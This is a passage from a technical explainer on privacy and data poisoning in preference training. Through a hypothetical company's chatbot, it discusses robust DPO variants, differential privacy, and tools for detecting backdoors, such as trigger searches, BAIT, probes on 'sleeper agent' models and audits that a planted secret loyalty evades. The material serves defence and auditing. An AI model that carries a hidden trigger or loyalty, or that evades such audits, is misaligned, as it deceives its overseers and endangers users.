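$F$ is the average DPO loss on the clean data, $\tilde F$ is the loss that Trim-K minimizes on the attacked data, and $N$ is the number of pairs. $s_{K+1}$ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. $B$ is the distortion from discarding pairs, which occurs even if nobody has tampered with the data. Under further assumptions, the bound also limits how far the trained parameters can be from those that clean training would produce.

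The calculated bound can't show that trimming is better than ordinary DPO, so only experiments can settle that. Yang and colleagues calculate $B$ in advance as $K s_{K+1}$ plus the sum of the $K$ highest scores, all divided by $N$. But $K$ flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$, which is less than $B$.

Their main experiment used 160,000 pairs based on Reddit votes. The model was a scorer with 384 parameters on top of fixed text features, far simpler than a language model. In each attack, 48,000 labels (30%) were wrong, which Yang and colleagues call a severe stress test. The "highest-score" attack flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K discards, and the "targeted" attack chose flips that would push the model away from what it would learn from the clean data. The table shows how far each trained model was, in KL divergence,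 from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean data, so lower is better.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty on parameter changes | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
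| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO, built for changes in the type of data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

When given the true error rate, rDPO was the best method against random flips, but under the targeted attack it ended up almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO. Trim-K alone also did worse than ordinary DPO under this attack, because it discarded only 42% of the flipped pairs. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and trimming added a little more.

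On clean data, however, the penalty moved the model further from the target than 30% random flips moved ordinary DPO. Trim-K's "no attack" figure applies only if the developer knows there is no attack and sets $K$ to zero. With $K$ at 48,000 on clean data, the distance was 0.018. In smaller experiments with only 5% targeted flips, the penalized methods ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO on all three datasets tested, including HH-RLHF.

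These attacks had no trigger. Trim-K scores pairs by how much their two answers differ, so there is no particular reason to expect it to discard the "marigold" pairs. PoisonBench is the closest test of a backdoor in full-size language models, and replacing DPO with any of four related methods made only a modest difference in that test. Brindle therefore has little reason to rely on a modified loss to stop a backdoor.

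### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes training partly random, so that adding or changing one record has only a limited effect on which model comes out. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible trained models. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, usually well below one divided by the number of records.

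Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the email to the plumber is in Brindle's dataset. At $\varepsilon=1$, and ignoring $\delta$, studying the model can multiply the odds by at most $e$, or about 2.7, so the attacker can become at most 73% sure. This limit holds for any attack, including future ones. At $\varepsilon=16$, the limit rises to a factor of 8.9 million, which guarantees almost no privacy.

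The standard training method is *DP-SGD*, which repeats these steps for each batch of records:

1. Calculate each record's gradient separately and shorten any gradient longer than a limit $C$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
2. Add up the shortened gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and use the result to update the model.
3. Count the privacy spent. Under the simplest rule, the costs add up, so three passes over the data at $\varepsilon=1$ each cost 3. More careful accounting can give a lower total.

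If DP-SGD didn't first limit the size of each record's gradient, an unusual record could have a gradient too large for the noise to hide. The noise is also the main cause of lost quality. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* shows that the total noise shrinks as batches get larger but grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which makes DP-SGD difficult for models with billions of parameters.

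### What private preference training costs

*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) was an early attempt to apply differential privacy to RLHF. Later results differ sharply on how much it reduces model performance.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* used DP-SGD to train Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on HH-RLHF. Even at the weak privacy setting of $\varepsilon=16$, the model learned very little. Its DPO loss fell from 0.693 to 0.688, compared with 0.62 without privacy. It ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for guessing. Training also took six times as long because the software had to handle each record's gradient separately.

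Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, report a much better result. They replaced DP-SGD with a private version of AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. These are the average scores that an outside reward model gave to the answers of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | No privacy |
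|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| PPO | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

There are two reasons to doubt the result that protection at $\varepsilon=3$ doesn't reduce quality. A model trained at $\varepsilon=0$ can't learn anything from the data, yet it scored higher than the model trained at $\varepsilon=1$. The published algorithm also limits the gradient of a whole batch, whereas the standard method limits each record's gradient. The new optimizer doesn't explain why the two groups disagree, because Chen and colleagues' DP-SGD runs also lost no quality at $\varepsilon=3$. The groups used different data and measures, so Brindle would have to run its own trial before assuming that it can protect whole records without losing too much quality.

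Chen and colleagues also point out that privacy losses add up across training stages that share records. If Brindle used the same pairs for SFT, the reward model and PPO at $\varepsilon=1$ each, the total $\varepsilon$ would be 3. Using different records at each stage would keep it at 1, but each stage would then have less data.

### Protecting the label, the record or the person

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on how the two datasets in the definition may differ.

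| What the limit protects | How the two datasets differ | Does it protect the plumber's phone number? |
|---|---|---|
| The label | One pair has its preference reversed | No |
| The whole record | One pair is missing or different | Yes, if the number is in only one pair |
| The person | All of one person's pairs are missing or different | Yes, if only that person's pairs contain it |

Label protection is the least demanding option. Its simplest version, *randomized response*, keeps each label with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$ and flips it otherwise. At $\varepsilon=1$, it flips 27% of labels, and ordinary DPO then trains on the flipped labels as if they were correct.

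*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* proposes PrivDPO, which avoids much of this damage. Reversing a label changes only one number in the DPO update, the weight of the pair, so only that number needs noise. The honest pair in the earlier example had a weight of 0.25. At $\varepsilon=1$, PrivDPO instead uses a weight of 0.83 with probability 73% and −1.33 with probability 27%, which still averages 0.25. If the label were reversed, the same two updates would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so seeing either one changes the odds that the label was reversed by a factor of at most $e$.

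The next table shows the share of HH-RLHF test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Method | ε | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Randomized response | 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Randomized response | 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

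At $\varepsilon=1$, PrivDPO lost one to three percentage points. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO's answers to those of ordinary DPO in 40% to 49% of comparisons. When the researchers tried to guess the labels from the trained models, ordinary DPO gave them an extra advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points on three datasets, while PrivDPO gave them less than one. The method worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters and took almost no extra time.

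SFT can undo this protection, because a model trained only on chosen answers reveals which answer each person chose, even if the later DPO stage is private. The researchers therefore trained equally on both answers during SFT. This hides each person's choice but also teaches the model to write rejected answers, some of which are harmful in a safety dataset.

Randomized response can also make tampering worse, depending on who alters the labels and when. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it by stretching the remaining signal by a factor of

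$$c=\frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1}$$

which is about 2.2 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 4.1 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, proved limits on the resulting error for both RLHF and DPO in a simplified linear model. If the attacker alters labels *before* the noise, the noise weakens the false labels too, and stretching only restores them. If the attacker alters them *after* the noise, stretching magnifies them. Where the data covers all features well, their limit treats 1% of labels altered after the noise like 2.2% altered before it. Collecting more data reduces the cost of privacy but not the damage from a fixed share of altered labels.

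Brindle therefore has to decide where to add the noise. If its app randomizes each user's choice on the phone, Brindle never learns the true choice, but an intruder who edits the collected file has a larger effect. Adding the noise during training avoids that problem, but Brindle then has to store the true labels securely.

Protecting all of a person's data together is the most demanding. One Brindle account can contribute 50 pairs, so a limit of $\varepsilon=1$ per pair guarantees only $\varepsilon=50$ for the account, which is no protection in practice. Brindle could instead combine each account's gradients and apply the limit $C$ to the total, so that a prolific user has no more influence than anyone else. It would first need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

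### Why the limit helps against poison, and why groups weaken it

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of *any* training outcome, so it applies to backdoors as well as privacy leaks. Suppose training on Brindle's clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that recommends the saucepan whenever "marigold" appears. At $\varepsilon=1$, one poisoned record can raise this to at most about 2.7 in a million, ignoring $\delta$.

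The limit is weaker against an attacker who controls several records. Each changed record multiplies the probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so changing $k$ records multiplies it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

| Poisoned records | Largest factor at ε = 1 | Highest possible chance of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 100% |

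With 14 coordinated records, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The allowance $\delta$ also grows with the size of the group. Brindle would need $\varepsilon=0.002$ per record to keep the factor at $e$ for the 500 pairs in the "marigold" example. The DP-SGD model described above learned little even at $\varepsilon=16$.

This is only a limit on the worst case, and a real attack may need far more than 14 records. Shortening the gradients helps even without the noise. In the earlier example, an ordinary DPO update gives a poisoned pair three times the weight of an honest one, but if both gradients are longer than $C$, they are cut to the same length. The noise can also keep the model from learning a pattern that appears in only a few records. That helps against a small attack, but the model may also fail to learn an honest safety warning about a rare type of wiring.

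Label protection probably helps less against a backdoor. PrivDPO keeps the average update the same as in ordinary DPO, so 500 flipped labels still push the model in the attacker's direction. Its noise makes each update less predictable, but much of it cancels out over hundreds of pairs.

### Teaching a model to be discreet

A developer can also train the model to prefer answers that withhold private data. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* proposes Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing (P3M), which adds preference pairs to the training data. In each pair, the chosen answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected answer reveals it. The DPO loss stays the same.

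They added 269, 538 or 1,076 such pairs to 1,000 ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF. The overall fall in membership inference largely disappears once the records are separated by type. These are the AUROC values for Gemma 2 2B:

| Privacy pairs added | All records | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Privacy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | – |
| 269 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
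| 538 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 1,076 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

When the most privacy pairs were added, the ordinary records were as exposed as before. The overall figure probably fell because the test now included many privacy pairs, which were hard to identify. Every run had 100 training steps, so adding privacy pairs left fewer steps for ordinary records. That may explain some of the improvement in the middle rows.

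The drop in the identifiers' probability doesn't show forgetting either, because the comparison model had never seen them. In a smaller, 270-million-parameter model, accuracy on harmlessness pairs also fell, from 46% to 43%, though both figures are worse than random guessing.

Yang and colleagues describe P3M as an experimental protocol with no formal guarantee. Training a chatbot to withhold private details may still stop it from repeating a customer's details in an ordinary conversation, but this could fail if someone words the request in an unfamiliar way or a developer later trains the model on other data. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from the record, so no prompt or later training can remove the protection. Anyone who adds such pairs should use invented identifiers, because a real one in a rejected answer would put the secret into the training data.

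### Choosing between DPO and a reward model

Training a separate reward model usually leaks less private text than DPO and makes poisoning harder, as long as the preference pairs aren't also used for SFT.

A reward model also makes differential privacy easier to apply. Anything computed from a differentially private result without using the data again is equally private. Brindle could train only the reward model privately, then run ordinary PPO on prompts from another source, and the chatbot would have the same privacy guarantee for the preference pairs. The reward model can be smaller than the chatbot, which reduces the noise. With DPO, Brindle would have to add the noise while training the chatbot.

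Reward models also have another advantage in theory. According to Zhou and colleagues, RLHF with a deliberately cautious reward estimate needs preference data that covers only the behaviour the developer wants, while DPO needs data that covers every behaviour the trained model could adopt, which is often much more. Ordinary PPO does not use this cautious estimate, so it may not have the same advantage.

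DPO remains simpler and cheaper, and it suits pairs that contain no private text and come from a supplier Brindle trusts. The 10,000 user-rated pairs are better suited to a privately trained reward model. The 70,000 downloaded pairs are already public, so the main concern is poisoning, which also favours using them only for a reward model, if at all.

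## Testing the trained model for a hidden backdoor

Some poisoned pairs may get past Brindle's screening and still affect the chatbot. Brindle can test the finished model, but a tester usually knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Ordinary test questions are the easiest way to start, and Brindle can use simple arithmetic to estimate how likely they are to reveal a backdoor.

### What ordinary testing can show

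Suppose Brindle asks its chatbot 3,000 typical repair questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot answered a share $p$ of such questions dangerously, the chance of getting no dangerous answers in the test would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so Brindle can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.1%. In general, after $n$ safe answers, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about $3/n$. With a limit of 0.1%, a chatbot that answers a million questions a year could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers.

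The limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way. If one customer in 10,000 mentions "marigold", the 3,000 questions have only a 26% chance of containing the word. If they don't contain it, a chatbot with a perfectly reliable backdoor gets the same result as a clean one. Even if the word appears, somebody has to notice that one answer left out the advice to switch off the power.

Testing a suspected word takes much less work. Brindle can ask the model 59 questions with and without "marigold" and compare the answers. If the backdoor affects at least 5% of triggered answers, Brindle has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But testing 1,000 suspected words would take 59,000 triggered answers, and some harmless words would seem to cause bad answers by chance. Brindle should therefore retest every apparent trigger on new questions.

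Benchmark scores can sometimes help reveal a backdoor. For the test collection described in *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each set-up, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%, falling in models taught to stop refusing and rising in models taught to be negative. Only someone who can train the matching clean model can detect such a shift.

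More specialised tests need different kinds of access:

| Test | Access needed | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Try candidate words one at a time | An interface and millions of answers | A ranked list of words |
| Search for a trigger with gradients | Weights | A candidate trigger |
| Search for a fixed planted answer | Probabilities of the next token | A suspected answer and a score |
| Scan for memorized poison | Weights | A ranked list of candidate triggers |
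| Probe internal activity | Weights | A score for each prompt |
| Compare with a clean model | Weights of both models | A ranked list of unusual subjects |

### Searching for the trigger

To run a gradient search, the auditor must first choose an unwanted answer to test for. The search starts with a few arbitrary tokens at the end of a prompt and uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make that answer more likely. It tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

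After their poisoning experiments, Rando and Tramèr ran a contest in 2024 in which participants had to find the backdoors in poisoned models. Because the participants knew the models were poisoned, the contest could not measure how often a search would report a backdoor in a clean model.

Hughes and colleagues gave their searchers the weights and told them which behaviour to look for, but not whether a model was poisoned. Three gradient methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead found *jailbreaks*, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests even though nobody planted them.

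Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. The real trigger caused the planted behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and ranked in the top three in 17. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the list contained the trigger and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. The method also takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every pair of tokens would take thousands of times as many.

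A high success rate doesn't prove that somebody planted the word. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, and an auditor could reject it without finding the trigger.

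They also used the weights to measure how far each candidate trigger suppressed the mechanism behind the model's normal behaviour. Keeping only candidates that suppressed it by at least 20% removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the method section gives the cut-off as 30%, so an auditor should check the cut-off on other models before relying on it.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify exactly. One model trained to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so a search may find the right subject but not the exact trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers from a known bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

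### Searching for the planted answer

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a scanner that looks for a fixed planted answer, such as an advertising slogan or a command, instead of searching for the trigger. If the first words of that answer appear only in poisoned records, the model learns to finish the answer once it has begun, even without the trigger.

They derive an approximate lower limit on the probability $Q(t)$ that the model produces the next planted token after the first $t-1$:

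$$Q(t)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta\,p_b^{\,2t/m}}{\eta\,p_b^{\,(t-1)/m}+(1-\eta)\,\dfrac{1-p_c^{\,1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the poisoning rate, $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $|V|$ is the model's vocabulary size. The term $p_b$ is the average probability of the complete planted answer when the trigger is present, and $p_c$ is the average probability of the correct answer in clean records. For a Llama 3 model with $\eta=0.01$, $p_b=0.8$, $p_c=0.15$ and $m=10$, the limit is at least 0.78 at every step. Because the vocabulary is so large, the second term in the denominator is negligible and $\eta$ cancels, so a low poisoning rate does little to help the attacker evade this test.

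BAIT works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and choose one token from the vocabulary as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all 20 prompts and add the most probable token. If several are close, look one token further ahead before choosing.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, giving up early if the probabilities are spread too widely.
4. Repeat for every possible first token, and flag the model if any answer has an average token probability above 0.9.

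One planted answer began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so picking the most likely token would have missed the planted answer. Looking one token ahead solved this problem, because the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

In tests on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm, judging by its published rates. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five gradient searches that had to find the trigger and the answer together. It also separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in a group of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. It detected backdoors in three OpenAI models even though the interface showed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

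Shen and colleagues planted most of these backdoors themselves, and nearly all had a fixed answer. Their attempt to evade BAIT required altered records equal to 40% of the training set and reduced the model's quality by a third. But BAIT has little to search for in a backdoor without a fixed answer, such as Rando and Tramèr's. It could find a backdoor that makes Brindle's chatbot repeat a saucepan slogan, but probably not one that makes it leave out safety advice, because those answers would be worded in many different ways.

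### Lessons from TrojAI

Twelve of the models in BAIT's main test came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. TrojAI began funding methods for detecting backdoors in 2020 and added methods for removing them in 2022. BAIT classified all 12 models correctly. This result is stronger evidence than most because the programme, not BAIT's developers, supplied the models. However, all 12 had the same base model, and the poisoned ones used fixed sentences as both triggers and answers.

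*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two approaches. One looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. This was fast and worked well on small models when clean and poisoned examples were available for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. The other works backwards from the model to find a trigger, and was arguably more successful as models grew. Methods developed for images often failed on text and took substantial work to adapt.

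Reese and colleagues also found "natural" backdoors, which nobody had planted. An image model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, for example, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. So an auditor who finds that a word changes Brindle's answers has found a fault, but needs other evidence, such as the training records, to show that somebody planted it.

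Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, which seems at odds with BAIT's perfect result. This is probably because they are concerned about triggers such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, while BAIT was tested on triggers that were fixed sentences.

### Scanning for memorized poison

A model may memorize poisoned examples just as it memorizes private text. Microsoft researchers used this to build a backdoor scanner that needs the model's weights but not its training data or any knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's three stages.

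First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects its output under 510 sampling settings. In 12 test models, this text resembled poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and extracts strings that keep recurring. Finally, it puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

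- The model's *attention*, which controls how much each token affects the processing of others, largely separates the trigger from the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs strongly from what the model would otherwise write.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models' backdoors required more of the trigger.

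*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft's researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

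Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for Brindle's 3,000 questions. If it is 5%, and one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor of the kind the scanner detects 88% of the time, only about 15% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

The scanner also assumes that the model learned its backdoor through SFT. Backdoors planted through PPO or DPO may leave less memorized poisoned data to extract, and these tests did not cover them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other kinds and should be one of several defences.

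### Probes of internal activity

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, reveal that it is about to carry out a backdoor's planted behaviour. They used a *linear probe*, which scores each prompt with a weighted sum of its activations. To choose the weights, they compared activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as the same question followed by opposite answers. None of these texts contained the trigger or the planted behaviour.

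*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished triggered prompts from others with an AUROC above 99%. The models were Anthropic's "sleeper agents", whose backdoors had survived safety training. The result was important because the probe needed no examples of the bad behaviour, but the models had a few strong backdoors that Anthropic had planted itself.

The probe also classifies prompts rather than models, so it can't detect a backdoor if the auditor never enters the trigger. It may be more useful for monitoring a live service, where a customer might enter the trigger by chance. But if Brindle's chatbot received 10,000 prompts a day and one contained "marigold", a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 100 harmless prompts.

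### Comparison with a clean model

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one can point to an unusual subject without a prompt that contains the exact trigger. The difficulty is that two models trained by different companies differ in thousands of harmless ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, reduce those differences first. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measure the remaining difference on new prompts:

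$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert$$

Here $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ denotes the suspect model's activations in layer $l$ at the end of prompt $x$, and $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ denotes the adjusted public model's. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The difference between the two models' activations should therefore be largest on prompts near the trigger.

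One backdoored model responded with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of test prompts, and the Harry Potter group ranked first even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone. In all eight backdoored models they tested, prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance. The researchers had backdoored four of these models themselves and obtained the other four from outside, including two that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned.

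Those two models also show the method's main weakness. Their triggers were arbitrary strings, so an auditor couldn't find them by testing related subjects. The activations differed sharply when the researchers supplied the real trigger, but an auditor wouldn't have it. Without it, the auditor might see large differences on harmful requests, but these can also occur between two clean models that refuse such requests differently.

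The method always produces a ranking, even for a clean model, and the tests don't show how often auditors would wrongly call a clean model poisoned. Some of the 518 groups were also deliberately close to the triggers. Signals were much weaker for possible political censorship in two Chinese models, a behaviour the researchers had not planted. Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their own backdoored models for the memorized poison that Microsoft's scanner relies on and found only weak evidence of it.

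### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, using a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams identified the objective. The fourth team, which had only an interface to the model and no access to the weights or training data, failed to identify it. Because the exercise used one altered model and no clean ones, it could not measure false alarms. The hidden objective also affected ordinary conversations, so the teams didn't have to find a rare trigger.

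*Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes a later test using Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, which holds many conversations with a model and scores them. The researchers gave Petri different amounts of information about a planted secret loyalty and read every transcript to see whether the loyalty had appeared. Audits that used only the model's interface failed to detect it. An automated auditor can hold far more conversations than a person, but it still has to come across a subject that reveals the loyalty.

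### Detecting a backdoor and removing it

A measurement that detects a backdoor may not help disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the change.

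In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it writes. Steering along a direction built from the six questions behind Anthropic's probe worked no better than using random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. No single adjustment worked across a whole model family without breaking the models.

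These results are consistent with Anthropic's AUROC, because the 2024 study measured detection and Harabor and colleagues measured control. But they mean that even if Brindle's probe succeeded, subtracting the probe's direction wouldn't be enough to repair the model. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss the damage steering does to written answers, so anyone attempting a repair should read what the repaired model writes.

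Cutting out parts of a model is also an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, compliance with triggered harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of a model's parts raised the backdoor's success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to chance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more promising method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, since a defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

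### Choosing tests for three auditors

Suppose a hardware shop offers Brindle's chatbot on its website and has access only to the interface. The shop should first ask the chatbot a few thousand realistic questions and report the result as an upper limit on how often it misbehaves on questions of that kind. It can then test specific words using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the word. It should start with words an attacker would have a reason to choose, such as the names of the shop, its competitors and its best-selling products. If the interface reveals token probabilities, the shop can also run BAIT. The shop still can't rule out a backdoor with an unusual trigger, so it should ask Brindle for the results of tests that use the model's weights.

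A company that downloads the chatbot's weights can run both BAIT and Microsoft's scanner. BAIT took an average of 13 minutes per model in the main test, so running time is no reason to skip it. If the company fears one particular behaviour, such as dangerous electrical advice, it can also try thousands of single words and measure how often each produces that behaviour. If a trustworthy model from the same family exists, comparing the chatbot with a clean model is worth the extra training. The company should treat every result as provisional and confirm it with new prompts.

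The team testing the model should also check that its tests can find the kind of backdoor it fears. It could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, using DPO on flipped preference pairs, and have a colleague who doesn't know the trigger run the same tests on that copy and on a clean one. If the colleague misses the planted backdoor, a negative result on the real model is only weak evidence that it has none.

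Brindle has the weights and the training data, so it can start with the suspicious words it found when screening its preference pairs rather than guess triggers at random. With 200 such words and 59 questions for each, Brindle would need 11,800 answers with the trigger and 11,800 without it.

If Brindle trained its own reward model, it can test that model with even less compute. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, the trigger lowered the 7B reward model's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. On 100 test pairs, chance typically moves accuracy by about five points, so a drop that large would stand out even among thousands of candidate words. Brindle would then have to test the chatbot with the same word.

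Finally, Brindle can train a second chatbot without the 70,000 downloaded pairs and compare the two. They would share a base model and most training settings, so they would have fewer harmless differences than Brindle's chatbot and another company's public model. If "marigold" changes the answers of the first chatbot but not the second, the downloaded pairs are the likely source. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, since both chatbots would have it.

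## Testing the trained model for leaked records

Brindle's redaction tool left personal information in about 170 pairs, and nobody knows which ones. To test whether the chatbot reveals such records, an auditor needs some records known to be in the training data and similar ones known not to be. A fair comparison group is hard to find after training, so Brindle should plan the audit beforehand.

### Planning the audit before training

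Brindle could proceed as follows:

1. Take about 2,000 of the 10,000 user-rated pairs, remove near-duplicates, and toss a coin for each customer account. Train on the pairs from accounts that come up heads, and keep the others out of every stage, including PPO's prompts.
2. Write 2,000 canaries, the made-up records that auditors plant to measure memorization. Each looks like a real pair but contains a random six-digit code. Plant a random half and keep the rest as controls.
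3. Choose the tests, thresholds and prompts.
4. Train the model exactly as for the final product.
5. Compare the planted canaries with the controls, and the training pairs with the pairs left out.

Each coin flip applies to a whole account because one customer's messages resemble each other. If some were in the training data, the others would be poor examples of unseen records.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the deployed model, so that the audit measures the model people will use. The canaries displace real data. In the main experiment, 3,000 canaries, each repeated ten times, replaced 6.4% of a collection of emails, though the researchers suggest using fewer in a real product.

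A code can go in several parts of a preference pair, and each position tests something different:

| Where the code appears | What it tests | Sign of memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Leakage from prompts in SFT, DPO or PPO | The code is unusually probable |
| Chosen answer only | Leakage from SFT and DPO | The code is unusually probable |
| Rejected answer only | Leakage from DPO | The code is unusually improbable |
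| Prompt and both answers | Records like the email to the plumber | The code is unusually probable when the prompt omits it |

Results from canaries in rejected answers are easy to misread without controls. In the P3M experiments, the invented identifiers in rejected answers became less probable, but Yang and colleagues tested only identifiers from the training pool. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the model memorized those identifiers as text to avoid or learned to avoid revealing any identifier. If it had memorized them, their probability would have fallen further than that of similar identifiers it had never seen.

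### Measuring exposure

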